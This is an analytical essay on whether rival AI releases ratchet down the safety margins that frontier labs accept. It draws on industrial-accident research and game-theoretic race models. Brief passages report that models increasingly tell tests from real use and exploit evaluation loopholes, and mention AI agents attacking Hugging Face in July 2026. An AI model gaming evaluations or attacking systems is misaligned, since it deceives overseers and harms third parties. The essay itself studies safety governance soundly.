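# Competitor releases as a ratchet on accepted safety margins in the AI industry

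## Safety margins and how organisations drift toward accidents

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and each company largely decides for itself when a new model is safe enough to release. If one company releases a model sooner than its competitors thought prudent, or with weaker protections, they may come to treat that as normal and lower their own standards. This process is a ratchet if standards fall easily in response to competitors but recover slowly or never. The idea comes from research on industrial accidents, which describes how a single organisation can slide toward disaster through a long series of decisions that each look sensible.

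### How a frontier model reaches the public

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta lead the field in late 2026, and xAI, which makes Grok, competes with them. Launches come close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra between 9 and 17 November 2026.

Chinese developers are some months behind, up to nine according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Many publish open weights, so anyone can download and run the trained model. Moonshot AI did this in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open model in the world. Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Baidu also publish weights. A developer cannot take a model back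 after publishing its weights, and any protections that ran on the developer's own servers do not cover downloaded copies.

Before a release, a developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model could do if misused or acting on its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as the most common concerns. The developer then compares the results with thresholds it has set in advance. OpenAI, for instance, has a "High" level for biology, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level above it, the company also requires safeguards during development.

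Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do: training it to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that detect misuse, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights from theft. Access limits have become common. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it. Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026).

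Once the company has test results and safeguards, it decides whether to release the model, and usually publishes a system card describing what it tested and found. The card for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers, among other things, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, whether the models obey restrictions, and whether they deceive users.

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR counted twelve in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Some frameworks also let the company change its safeguards because of what other developers do. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but most risk management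 remains voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts.

### The margin and its proxies

A model's safety margin is the distance between the conditions under which a firm releases it and the conditions under which its release would cause serious harm. The accepted margin is the smallest safety margin a firm treats as normal when it decides to release. Nobody can observe the safety margin directly, because nobody knows which further cut to the tests or safeguards would have caused harm. In practice, a firm settles on a set of conditions, such as a number of weeks of testing or a particular classifier, and the accepted margin is whatever distance those conditions leave.

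Outsiders therefore have to judge the margin by what they can observe: how long a firm tests, how strong its safeguards are, the threshold at which it withholds a model, and how much it discloses. Any of these can mislead.

Two more weeks of testing help only if the tests can find the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A firm could therefore lose safety margin even if it kept its testing time constant, while a firm with better automated tests could halve the time without losing any.

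How well a safeguard protects depends on the model behind it. A classifier that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for one that is much better at planning a cyberattack. Figures about safeguards are also ambiguous. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than its predecessor, but either a more accurate or a more lenient classifier could produce that drop.

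People have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so thresholds are less firm than they look. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds in its framework and defends them for their flexibility, so the wording can stay the same while the judgement shifts. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The safeguards were a cautious response to that doubt, but the companies still released the models without resolving it.

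Disclosure is probably the weakest proxy for the safety margin. A firm that looks harder for failures finds more to report, so a longer list of failures in a system card may reflect a more careful company. Outside inspection should help somewhat. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to internal models and monitoring systems. Even those evaluators will be looking at tests and safeguards, and will have to infer how close a system is to causing harm.

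### Rasmussen's boundaries

Engineers in older industries met the same difficulty, and the best-known account of its consequences is *Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997). Accident reports named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases, which Rasmussen thought explained very little. Workers don't normally follow rules to the letter, and civil servants who want to obstruct their employer do so by following them exactly. After any accident, an investigator can therefore find somebody who broke a rule by following established practice. From court reports on the chemical plants at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Zeebrugge ferry and the Chernobyl reactor, Rasmussen concluded that the organisations' behaviour had moved systematically toward an accident under pressure to cut costs.

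He called this movement migration and explained it with a map, on which an organisation's everyday practice is a position inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can bear. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, the staff cannot keep up. Beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, the work itself goes wrong, and an accident may follow if nobody can reverse the step.

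Inside the space, people are largely free to try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. On their own, these variations would have no consistent direction. But management presses for efficiency, which moves practice away from economic failure, and staff look for the easiest way of working, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures push practice toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

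Organisations can drift toward an accident without anyone choosing to. Savings in money or effort are visible at once, but most hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on which defences other people have already weakened. Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Its design, equipment added by the shipyard, and excess loads of trucks and passengers had reduced its stability. The company had also transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put its crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. Each decision made sense to the department that made it, but no department could see their combined effect.

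Safety work pushes against the pressures toward efficiency and least effort. Rasmussen thought a campaign for safety culture could hold the margin only for as long as someone kept it up, because those pressures never stop. He also thought widening the margin would not be enough, since people adapt to the extra room and use it up. He preferred to find the boundary, make it visible, and let people learn to work near it.

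That remedy is hard to apply to frontier AI. Rasmussen held that for rare and unacceptable accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown, designers cannot learn from past cases and need reliable models that predict how an accident would unfold. OpenAI describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable, as an aspiration for AI training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges how difficult it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

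The evidence for migration itself is also weak in one respect, because Rasmussen drew heavily on inquiries into disasters, which miss organisations that drifted a little and stopped. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described in a variety of scenarios. This suggests that the account is coherent, but it cannot show how often real organisations behave that way.

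### The boundary that moves

Rasmussen's map has an accident boundary, the line where accidents begin. People at work cannot see it, so they steer by what Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, a study of patient safety in hospitals, called the marginal boundary. This is the limit that an organisation regards as acceptable, some way short of where it thinks accidents start. Crossing it on purpose violates the organisation's norms, and when people notice that they have crossed it, they hurry back. For AI releases, the accepted margin is the distance from the marginal boundary to the accident boundary.

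The marginal boundary is set by social convention, so it can move. Cook and Rasmussen describe organisations "flirting with the margin". They cross the boundary without an accident, and over time it shifts outward until what used to be exceptional is routine. One hospital regularly began operations before an intensive-care bed was free, expecting one to open up. Once, the patient was already under anaesthetic when the team learned that the expected bed was not available, and they had to cancel the operation.

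In Cook and Rasmussen's model, standards recover in steps, usually after a painful accident becomes public, so the drift it describes is not yet a ratchet in the strict sense. But recovery waits for an accident, since only accidents give unambiguous information about where the true boundary lies. Better technology does not solve this by itself. They expected that new information systems in hospitals might push the accident boundary outward, and that the marginal boundary might then creep after it and cancel the gain. The same could happen with AI safeguards if a firm treats each improvement as permission to release something more dangerous. Cook and Rasmussen also conceded that there was little research on how such boundaries move, and twenty years later the AI industry has no agreed way to measure that movement.

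The most detailed history of a moving boundary concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets failed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Vaughan (2015) found a recurring sequence in NASA's handling of earlier trouble in those joints. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard slid from conservative in 1977 to very risky by 1986 without anybody noticing how far it had moved. Engineers had tried fixes such as a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle's repeated safe returns made these seem to work, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study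 of the ‘Normalization of Deviance’*.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Rasmussen's workers bend the rules because the rules do not fit the job, but Vaughan found "no intentional managerial wrongdoing, no rule violations, no conspiracy" (quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *safety in mind normalisation of deviance*, 2017). The people involved followed the procedure and approved a little more each time. An AI company could likewise follow its framework at every release while its idea of an acceptable test result drifted. All twelve of the policies METR surveyed also provide for their own revision. One disaster does not necessarily end the drift. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after foam broke off its fuel tank and damaged the heat shield. Foam loss was another known problem that had come to look minor after years of safe flights.

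### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why a good record is poor protection. Suppose an AI company tests each model for 30 days, and one model in twenty has a flaw that would cause serious harm after release. Testing finds such a flaw at a steady rate, so the chance of missing it after *t* days is e^(−t/10). The chance of serious harm from any one release is then 0.05 × e^(−t/10).

| Days of testing | Chance of missing a flaw | Chance of serious harm per release |
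|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 61% | 3.0% |

One launch is running late, and a manager points out that the last ten days of testing have found nothing in recent models. The company cuts testing from 30 days to 20. Four releases go by without an accident, and 20 days becomes the normal length. Under the next deadline, the company uses the same argument to cut testing to 10 days, and later to 5. The risk per release is then twelve times what it was at 30 days. Yet with four releases at each length, there is a 79% chance that all sixteen go without an accident, in which case the company sincerely believes the longer tests were wasteful. At each cut, people compared the new length with the previous one, and nobody had any reason to compare 5 days with 30.

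The numbers are invented, and real testing would give the company more evidence than accidents alone. A flaw that turns up on day nine of a ten-day test is a warning that the test may be too short, but staff can also read it as proof that ten days is enough. How they read it will depend on the deadline.

Like the organisations in the research, this company has no rivals. Cook and Rasmussen wrote about the inside of a hospital, and Vaughan about a space agency and its contractors. Competition is central to Rasmussen's argument, but he treats it as an outside pressure on each organisation. His map of the shipping industry connects shipowners with shipyards, underwriters and regulators, but it does not show a shipowner deciding that less care is enough because a competitor took less care and its ship returned safely.

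## How one firm's release changes what its rivals accept

Rasmussen's main example of an accident involved more than one organisation. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took on water and capsized, killing 193 people. Some of the decisions Rasmussen traced were made outside the company that ran the ferry. Truck companies carried excess loads, for example, and the shipyard added equipment. Each organisation was looking after its own costs, and they had no common manager who could have added up the effects.

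He found a similar pattern when he mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents. The shipping market was depressed in the 1980s, and competition neutralised the underwriters who insured ships and the national administrations that regulated them. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, and the two groups failed to inform legislators adequately. Shipyards relied on established practice while the technology changed quickly. Competition weakened the checks on every owner, whether or not any owner copied another.

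The extended model adds copying between companies. Each AI company has its own version of Rasmussen's map, and a release by one company can move a rival's boundaries, or the rival's idea of where they are, even if the rival has done nothing.

### How a rival's release reaches a firm's decisions

How long a company can afford to hold back a finished model depends on what its customers could buy instead, so a rival's release can bring the boundary of economic failure closer. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, and the open-weight developers don't slow down, each extra month of testing uses up about a quarter of an American company's lead. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic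 warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sceptical of the company.

Competition does not affect all safety work equally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring frontier AI, points out that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest in preventing many types of accident. A company whose AI agent deletes customers' files will lose customers. But the article also argues that AI companies neglect research into potential catastrophes. Customers cannot tell whether a developer spent three weeks or six testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and few would pay more for the longer test. A rival's early release therefore probably puts the most pressure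 on developers to cut back the tests that matter most for preventing serious harm.

A release also changes what people around a company call normal. Customers who have used a rival's more permissive model start to complain about refusals they used to put up with. A regulator judging whether eight weeks of testing is reasonable will probably ask what other companies do. Staff at different companies also talk to each other. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on a joint statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The employees who signed it were pushing for caution, but the same contacts can spread news that a competitor dropped a test without consequences.

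After a rival's release, the people inside a company who argue for caution lose one of their arguments. Before it, a safety lead who wants four more weeks can say that no serious developer goes without them. Afterwards, a product manager can reply that one just did and nothing happened. The company can use the rival's release as a precedent, whereas NASA's precedents for accepting O-ring damage came from its own flights.

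A company that treats a rival's uneventful launch as a precedent is relying on poor evidence, because one such launch hardly helps to tell a careful company from a reckless one. In the earlier invented example, even a release after only 5 days of tests has a 97% chance of causing no serious harm.

### What rivals can and cannot see

Rivals can see a developer's launch dates, published safety frameworks and system cards, and they can try a released model to learn which requests it refuses. But they cannot see how long the developer really tested the model, what problems the developer found and left unfixed, or how close the model is to causing harm.

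Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a company cannot fully assess a rival's safeguards by trying out its model. The rival may keep some safeguards confidential, the model's answers may not reveal measures taken before release, and different training techniques can give equivalent protection. Published test results may rest on methods that outsiders cannot compare. Companies struggle to judge the risk level of even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

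Rivals can see how quickly a company releases a model, but they mostly can't see how carefully the company tested it. If a company halves its testing time because its automated tests have improved, its rivals see only an early launch and may conclude that half the time is enough for their own slower tests.

Extra caution can go unnoticed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The author does believe that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal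 risk. But rivals who don't hear of a delay, or don't believe in it, have nothing to match. Companies equally willing to copy safety cuts and safety improvements could therefore still copy more cuts. The bias is only partial, because rivals also won't copy a skipped test they never hear about.

### Four processes that look alike

If three AI companies all shorten their testing in the same spring, at least four processes could be the cause, and they call for different remedies.

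In a race to the bottom, each company cuts safety because its rivals do or may. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which one company reduces its testing to deploy faster and the others feel pressure to do the same. The companies may all know that the shorter tests are too short, and they would go back to longer ones if a law removed the commercial advantage of cutting them.

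In a ratchet, accepted safety margins recover slowly or not at all after the advantage of shorter tests is removed, because companies have come to regard those tests as normal. The margins can fall quickly or slowly. Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden drop, which a single defector sets off, from a "boiling frog" effect, in which companies add small risks that each look justified until the total is large. Either could become a ratchet if the margins then failed to recover.

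Even without commercial pressure, a company that doesn't know how much testing is enough may take a rival's choice as a sign that the rival knows something, and copy it. This can be reasonable, and it can raise standards as well as lower them. It goes wrong if the rival was guessing too, or if a third company treats the two companies' choices as independent evidence when one copied the other.

A common shock is an outside event that changes several companies' practices at once, without any of them responding to another. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. If several companies tightened their controls that autumn, an outsider might think they were following a leader when they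 were all reacting to the attack.

Timing alone rarely shows whether one firm is responding to another or both are responding to the same pressure. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposals for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but its leaders had probably already been preparing their proposals under the same public pressure, since a few hours is not long to work out a position on superintelligence.

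### The conditions for a ratchet

A ratchet requires companies to respond to their rivals, and to respond more when a rival lowers its safety standards than when it raises them. If companies ignored one another, a lapse at one would not spread. If they responded equally to lowered and raised standards, standards would rise as readily as they fell.

There is some evidence that people respond to rivals' safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to switch to safe development after an opponent had played safe, so the experiment doesn't show that unsafe choices influence rivals more than safe ones do. The result is also exploratory, because the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses.

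Amodei thinks companies respond strongly when a rival improves its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this being true, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". It is still unclear whether companies respond more strongly when a rival cuts its safety margins, and the case for a ratchet depends on whether they do.

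In an example with invented numbers, firms A, B and C each test every model for 10 weeks. Firm A cuts its testing to 4 weeks for one round of releases. B and C move halfway toward that, to 7 weeks, and A returns to 10. From then on, all three follow the same rule in each round. If any rival tests for less time, a firm moves halfway down to the shortest testing time among its rivals. Otherwise, it moves a tenth of the way up to the longest.

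| Round | Firm A (weeks) | Firms B and C (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 7.66 | 7.47 |
| Eventually | 7.5 | 7.5 |

After round 2, Firm A tests for 10 weeks and its rivals for 7. In each later round, A shortens its testing by half of the remaining gap and the others lengthen theirs by a tenth of it. A therefore moves five times as far as they do, and they meet at 7.5 weeks. A reversed its initial cut immediately, but it permanently loses 2.5 weeks of testing because its rivals had already shortened theirs.

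If firms also moved halfway when increasing their testing time, they would settle at 8.5 weeks, still below 10. Equal responses therefore do not undo a cut by themselves, but they give increases as much effect as cuts. If A had instead tested for 16 weeks in one round, equal responses would have lifted all three firms to 11.5 weeks, compared with only 10.1 under the unequal rule. Under the unequal rule, a second one-round cut to 4 weeks would lower the firms from 7.5 weeks to about 6.

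The rule leaves out a firm's own judgement of how much testing it needs, which matters because even a weak pull back toward 10 weeks would eventually restore the old standard. The loss is permanent only for firms that take their standards entirely from one another, and for other firms the question is how long recovery takes.

### Why recovery may be slow

A developer cannot recall published weights. If rivals weakened their safeguards because an open-weight model was already available, that reason will remain.

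Customers also get used to frequent releases. A business that plans around launches as close together as those of November 2026 will see a longer wait as a sign of trouble.

Inside a company, precedents outlast the circumstances that produced them. If a company cuts testing from ten weeks to seven, then after five releases it has five approvals on file for the shorter period, and its newer staff have never worked any other way. Anyone who wants to restore the ten weeks has to show what the extra three would have caught, but has no evidence because nobody ran those tests.

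A firm that tightens its safety margins alone also risks losing ground to rivals. One obstacle to slowing AI research is that each firm expects a rival to press ahead if it slows down, according to the theoretical paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). American companies also fear losing the lead to China, Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

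Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial counterexample, since the company tightened its safety margin without waiting for its rivals. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time, and the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

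Holding back a finished model seems to hurt a company's competitive position more than earlier caution does. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. If that is typical, companies will find it easier to add caution early in development, where customers don't notice, than to restore a longer wait before release.

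### Where the analogy is weak

At Zeebrugge, the shipping company's managers employed the captain and set the timetable, and they could have required somebody to confirm that the doors were shut. Nobody manages Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together, so nobody can correct a shared drift in the safety margins they accept. Amodei writes in his September essay that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

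The separation between companies also offers some protection. The Herald capsized because several organisations' decisions affected the same ship, whereas an AI company that keeps its ten weeks of testing still gets most of the benefit for its own models. It loses some of that benefit because people can combine models, and Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. One company's safe limit therefore depends partly on its rivals' safeguards, as the ferry crew's safe limit depended on the truck companies' loads.

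Nobody knows where the accident boundary lies. Rasmussen separated well-defined hazards, such as the energy stored in a power plant, from poorly defined ones, such as the many small dangers of a construction site. Frontier AI seems closer to the construction site, but with much larger possible losses. When three firms go from 10 weeks of testing to 7.5, they may have moved toward an accident, or they may have cut 2.5 weeks of testing that would have caught nothing. Until somebody can tell which, nobody can apply Rasmussen's remedy, which is to make the boundary visible.

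Finally, each new frontier model is a somewhat different hazard, whereas the Herald was the same ship at Calais and at Zeebrugge. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, argued that when hazards and the means of controlling them change frequently, risk management can no longer rely on responses to past accidents. AI companies' safety margins can therefore shrink without any ratchet if models become dangerous faster than tests improve.

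Rising capability can also interrupt a ratchet. When a manager cites a rival's uneventful launch, the rival's model is usually older and weaker, and cautious colleagues can point that out. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its delay. It had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. A company that sets a new standard for each generation has less reason to rely on its rivals' old precedents, although their launch dates will still put pressure on it.

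## Race models and experiments on cutting safety

Since at least 2013, game theorists have modelled how competition affects how careful AI developers are. In most of these race models, developers fully understand the danger and accept it because a rival is close behind, unlike the engineers in Vaughan's history of the Challenger disaster, who gradually stopped seeing the danger. More recently, researchers have run experiments that put people, and then language models, in the developers' place.

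### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, which represents how fast it could go without precautions, given its talent and money. Each team also picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because nobody uses their AI.

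A team gets 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for its rival to win, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the strongest leads the second strongest by a gap of Δ. If the leader picks a safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by picking a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the second team overtakes if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore picks a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better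 by changing its own choice alone.

For example, two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, a gap of 0.3. If enmity is 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.6 and the chance falls to 40%.

Extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ for two teams and a sixth for five. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's rules under each of its three assumptions about what the teams know. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, all pick a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability *c* picks *c*/(1 + *e*(*n*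 − 1)).

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information also increases the risk. In the table, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always safest. A leader that knows a rival is right behind it has to cut its precautions sharply, whereas a team that knows nothing can only guard against an average rival. But at an enmity of 0.5, teams are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, because a leader can see when it has a comfortable lead.

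The balance between skill and risk-taking also matters a lot. If μ is 4 instead of 1, capabilities differ more and precautions slow a team relatively little. The chance of disaster for two teams with full enmity and full information then falls from 67% to 23%.

In this model, the leader cuts its precautions because a rival is close, even if the rival has not cut anything, and would restore them as soon as the gap widened. No company copies another. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas frontier companies sell competing AI models side by side, so a careless company can do harm without winning anything.

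### Laggards who cut corners

In the 2013 model with full information, a wider gap always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft about races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the effect of a wider gap depends on how hostile the competitors are. In their model, players learn about a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period they can wait until they understand it better or use it now, in either a more capable version or a safer one.

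The laggard waits if the players are only moderately hostile or if it is far behind. The risk is then lower than if it caught up. If the players are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it gambles on a version it does not understand, and the leader may take more risk in response. In that case, the world would be safer if the laggard caught up. Two American companies competing for subscribers are probably closer to the moderate case than American and Chinese developers whose governments see a contest for power, although the model provides no way to measure this.

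Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. When a technology is quite dangerous, making it somewhat safer can lead a player to deploy a more powerful version that it would otherwise have held back. Total risk rises until the technology reaches a certain level of safety, and further improvements reliably help only after that. Cook and Rasmussen worried about a similar effect in hospitals, where they expected staff to use up the extra safety margin that better technology gave them.

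### When two firms slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study whether two profit-seeking firms would ever pace themselves unless a government made them. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, representing something like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time, and the hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls and usually rises as the firm gets further above the threshold.

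A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α > β.

Two comparisons give the main result. The first is between racing together forever and pacing together forever at speed *g*, when both firms are at the threshold. Racing makes both firms faster by 1 − *g*. A firm's own extra progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's lowers them at rate β, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth. If the hazard is lower than that, racing pays better and pacing cannot last.

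Suppose a firm has a small lead and its rival will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. But the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α and doesn't recover the β, because its rival hasn't slowed. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above this higher figure.

Because the hazard can rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. The example column below uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, from one of their illustrations.

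| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The illustration of the middle region uses an effective hazard of 0.9. If both firms paced from a tie at the threshold, each would earn 0.4 for every unit of its starting profit. Against a racing rival, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 if it races immediately and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up. Both firms would be about 16% better off pacing together, but the one that slows first loses about 1.5%.

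Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, firms can still race even if safety research is almost as fast as development. The firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

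The model covers speed but not testing. In it, firms become unsafe only by getting ahead of a threshold that rises on its own, and they always know where that threshold is. In reality, companies fund some of the safety research that raises the threshold, and nobody knows where it is.

### Hidden capabilities

In the basic version, firms see each other's progress as it happens. In a second version, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. Both firms start out pacing and in effect agree that each will race if it sees the other racing. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because neither firm can go faster than full speed. A longer lag means a larger permanent lead, so it makes cheating more attractive.

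Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is low enough and lasts at any lag if it is high enough, so the lag matters only for hazards in between. Suppose the hazard takes a single constant value as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, with α, β and *g* as before and a discount rate of 3. The longest lag at which pacing can last is then as follows.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
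|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 units of time |
| 0.9 | 0.61 units of time |
| 1 or more | Any |

A unit of time is however long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability, so it can't be converted into months. The comparison between rows is more useful. When the danger is only slightly above the level at which firms start to benefit from pacing, a fairly short period of secrecy is enough to make pacing break down.

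Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. OpenAI's agreement to give four evaluators access to its internal models is a step in that direction, but it helps pacing only if rivals learn what the evaluators see. Information about rivals was mostly dangerous in the 2013 model. It helps in the 2026 model because firms interact repeatedly, so a firm that sees a rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow.

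### A race that danger does not slow

Fudenberg and Koh's optimism about high risk depends on a firm being able to reduce the danger by holding back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, removes that possibility. In his model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and the first to succeed takes nearly everything. If the first player's system causes a catastrophe, the other suffers just as much. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second.

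Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though the expected value of deploying is negative. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. He also concludes that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

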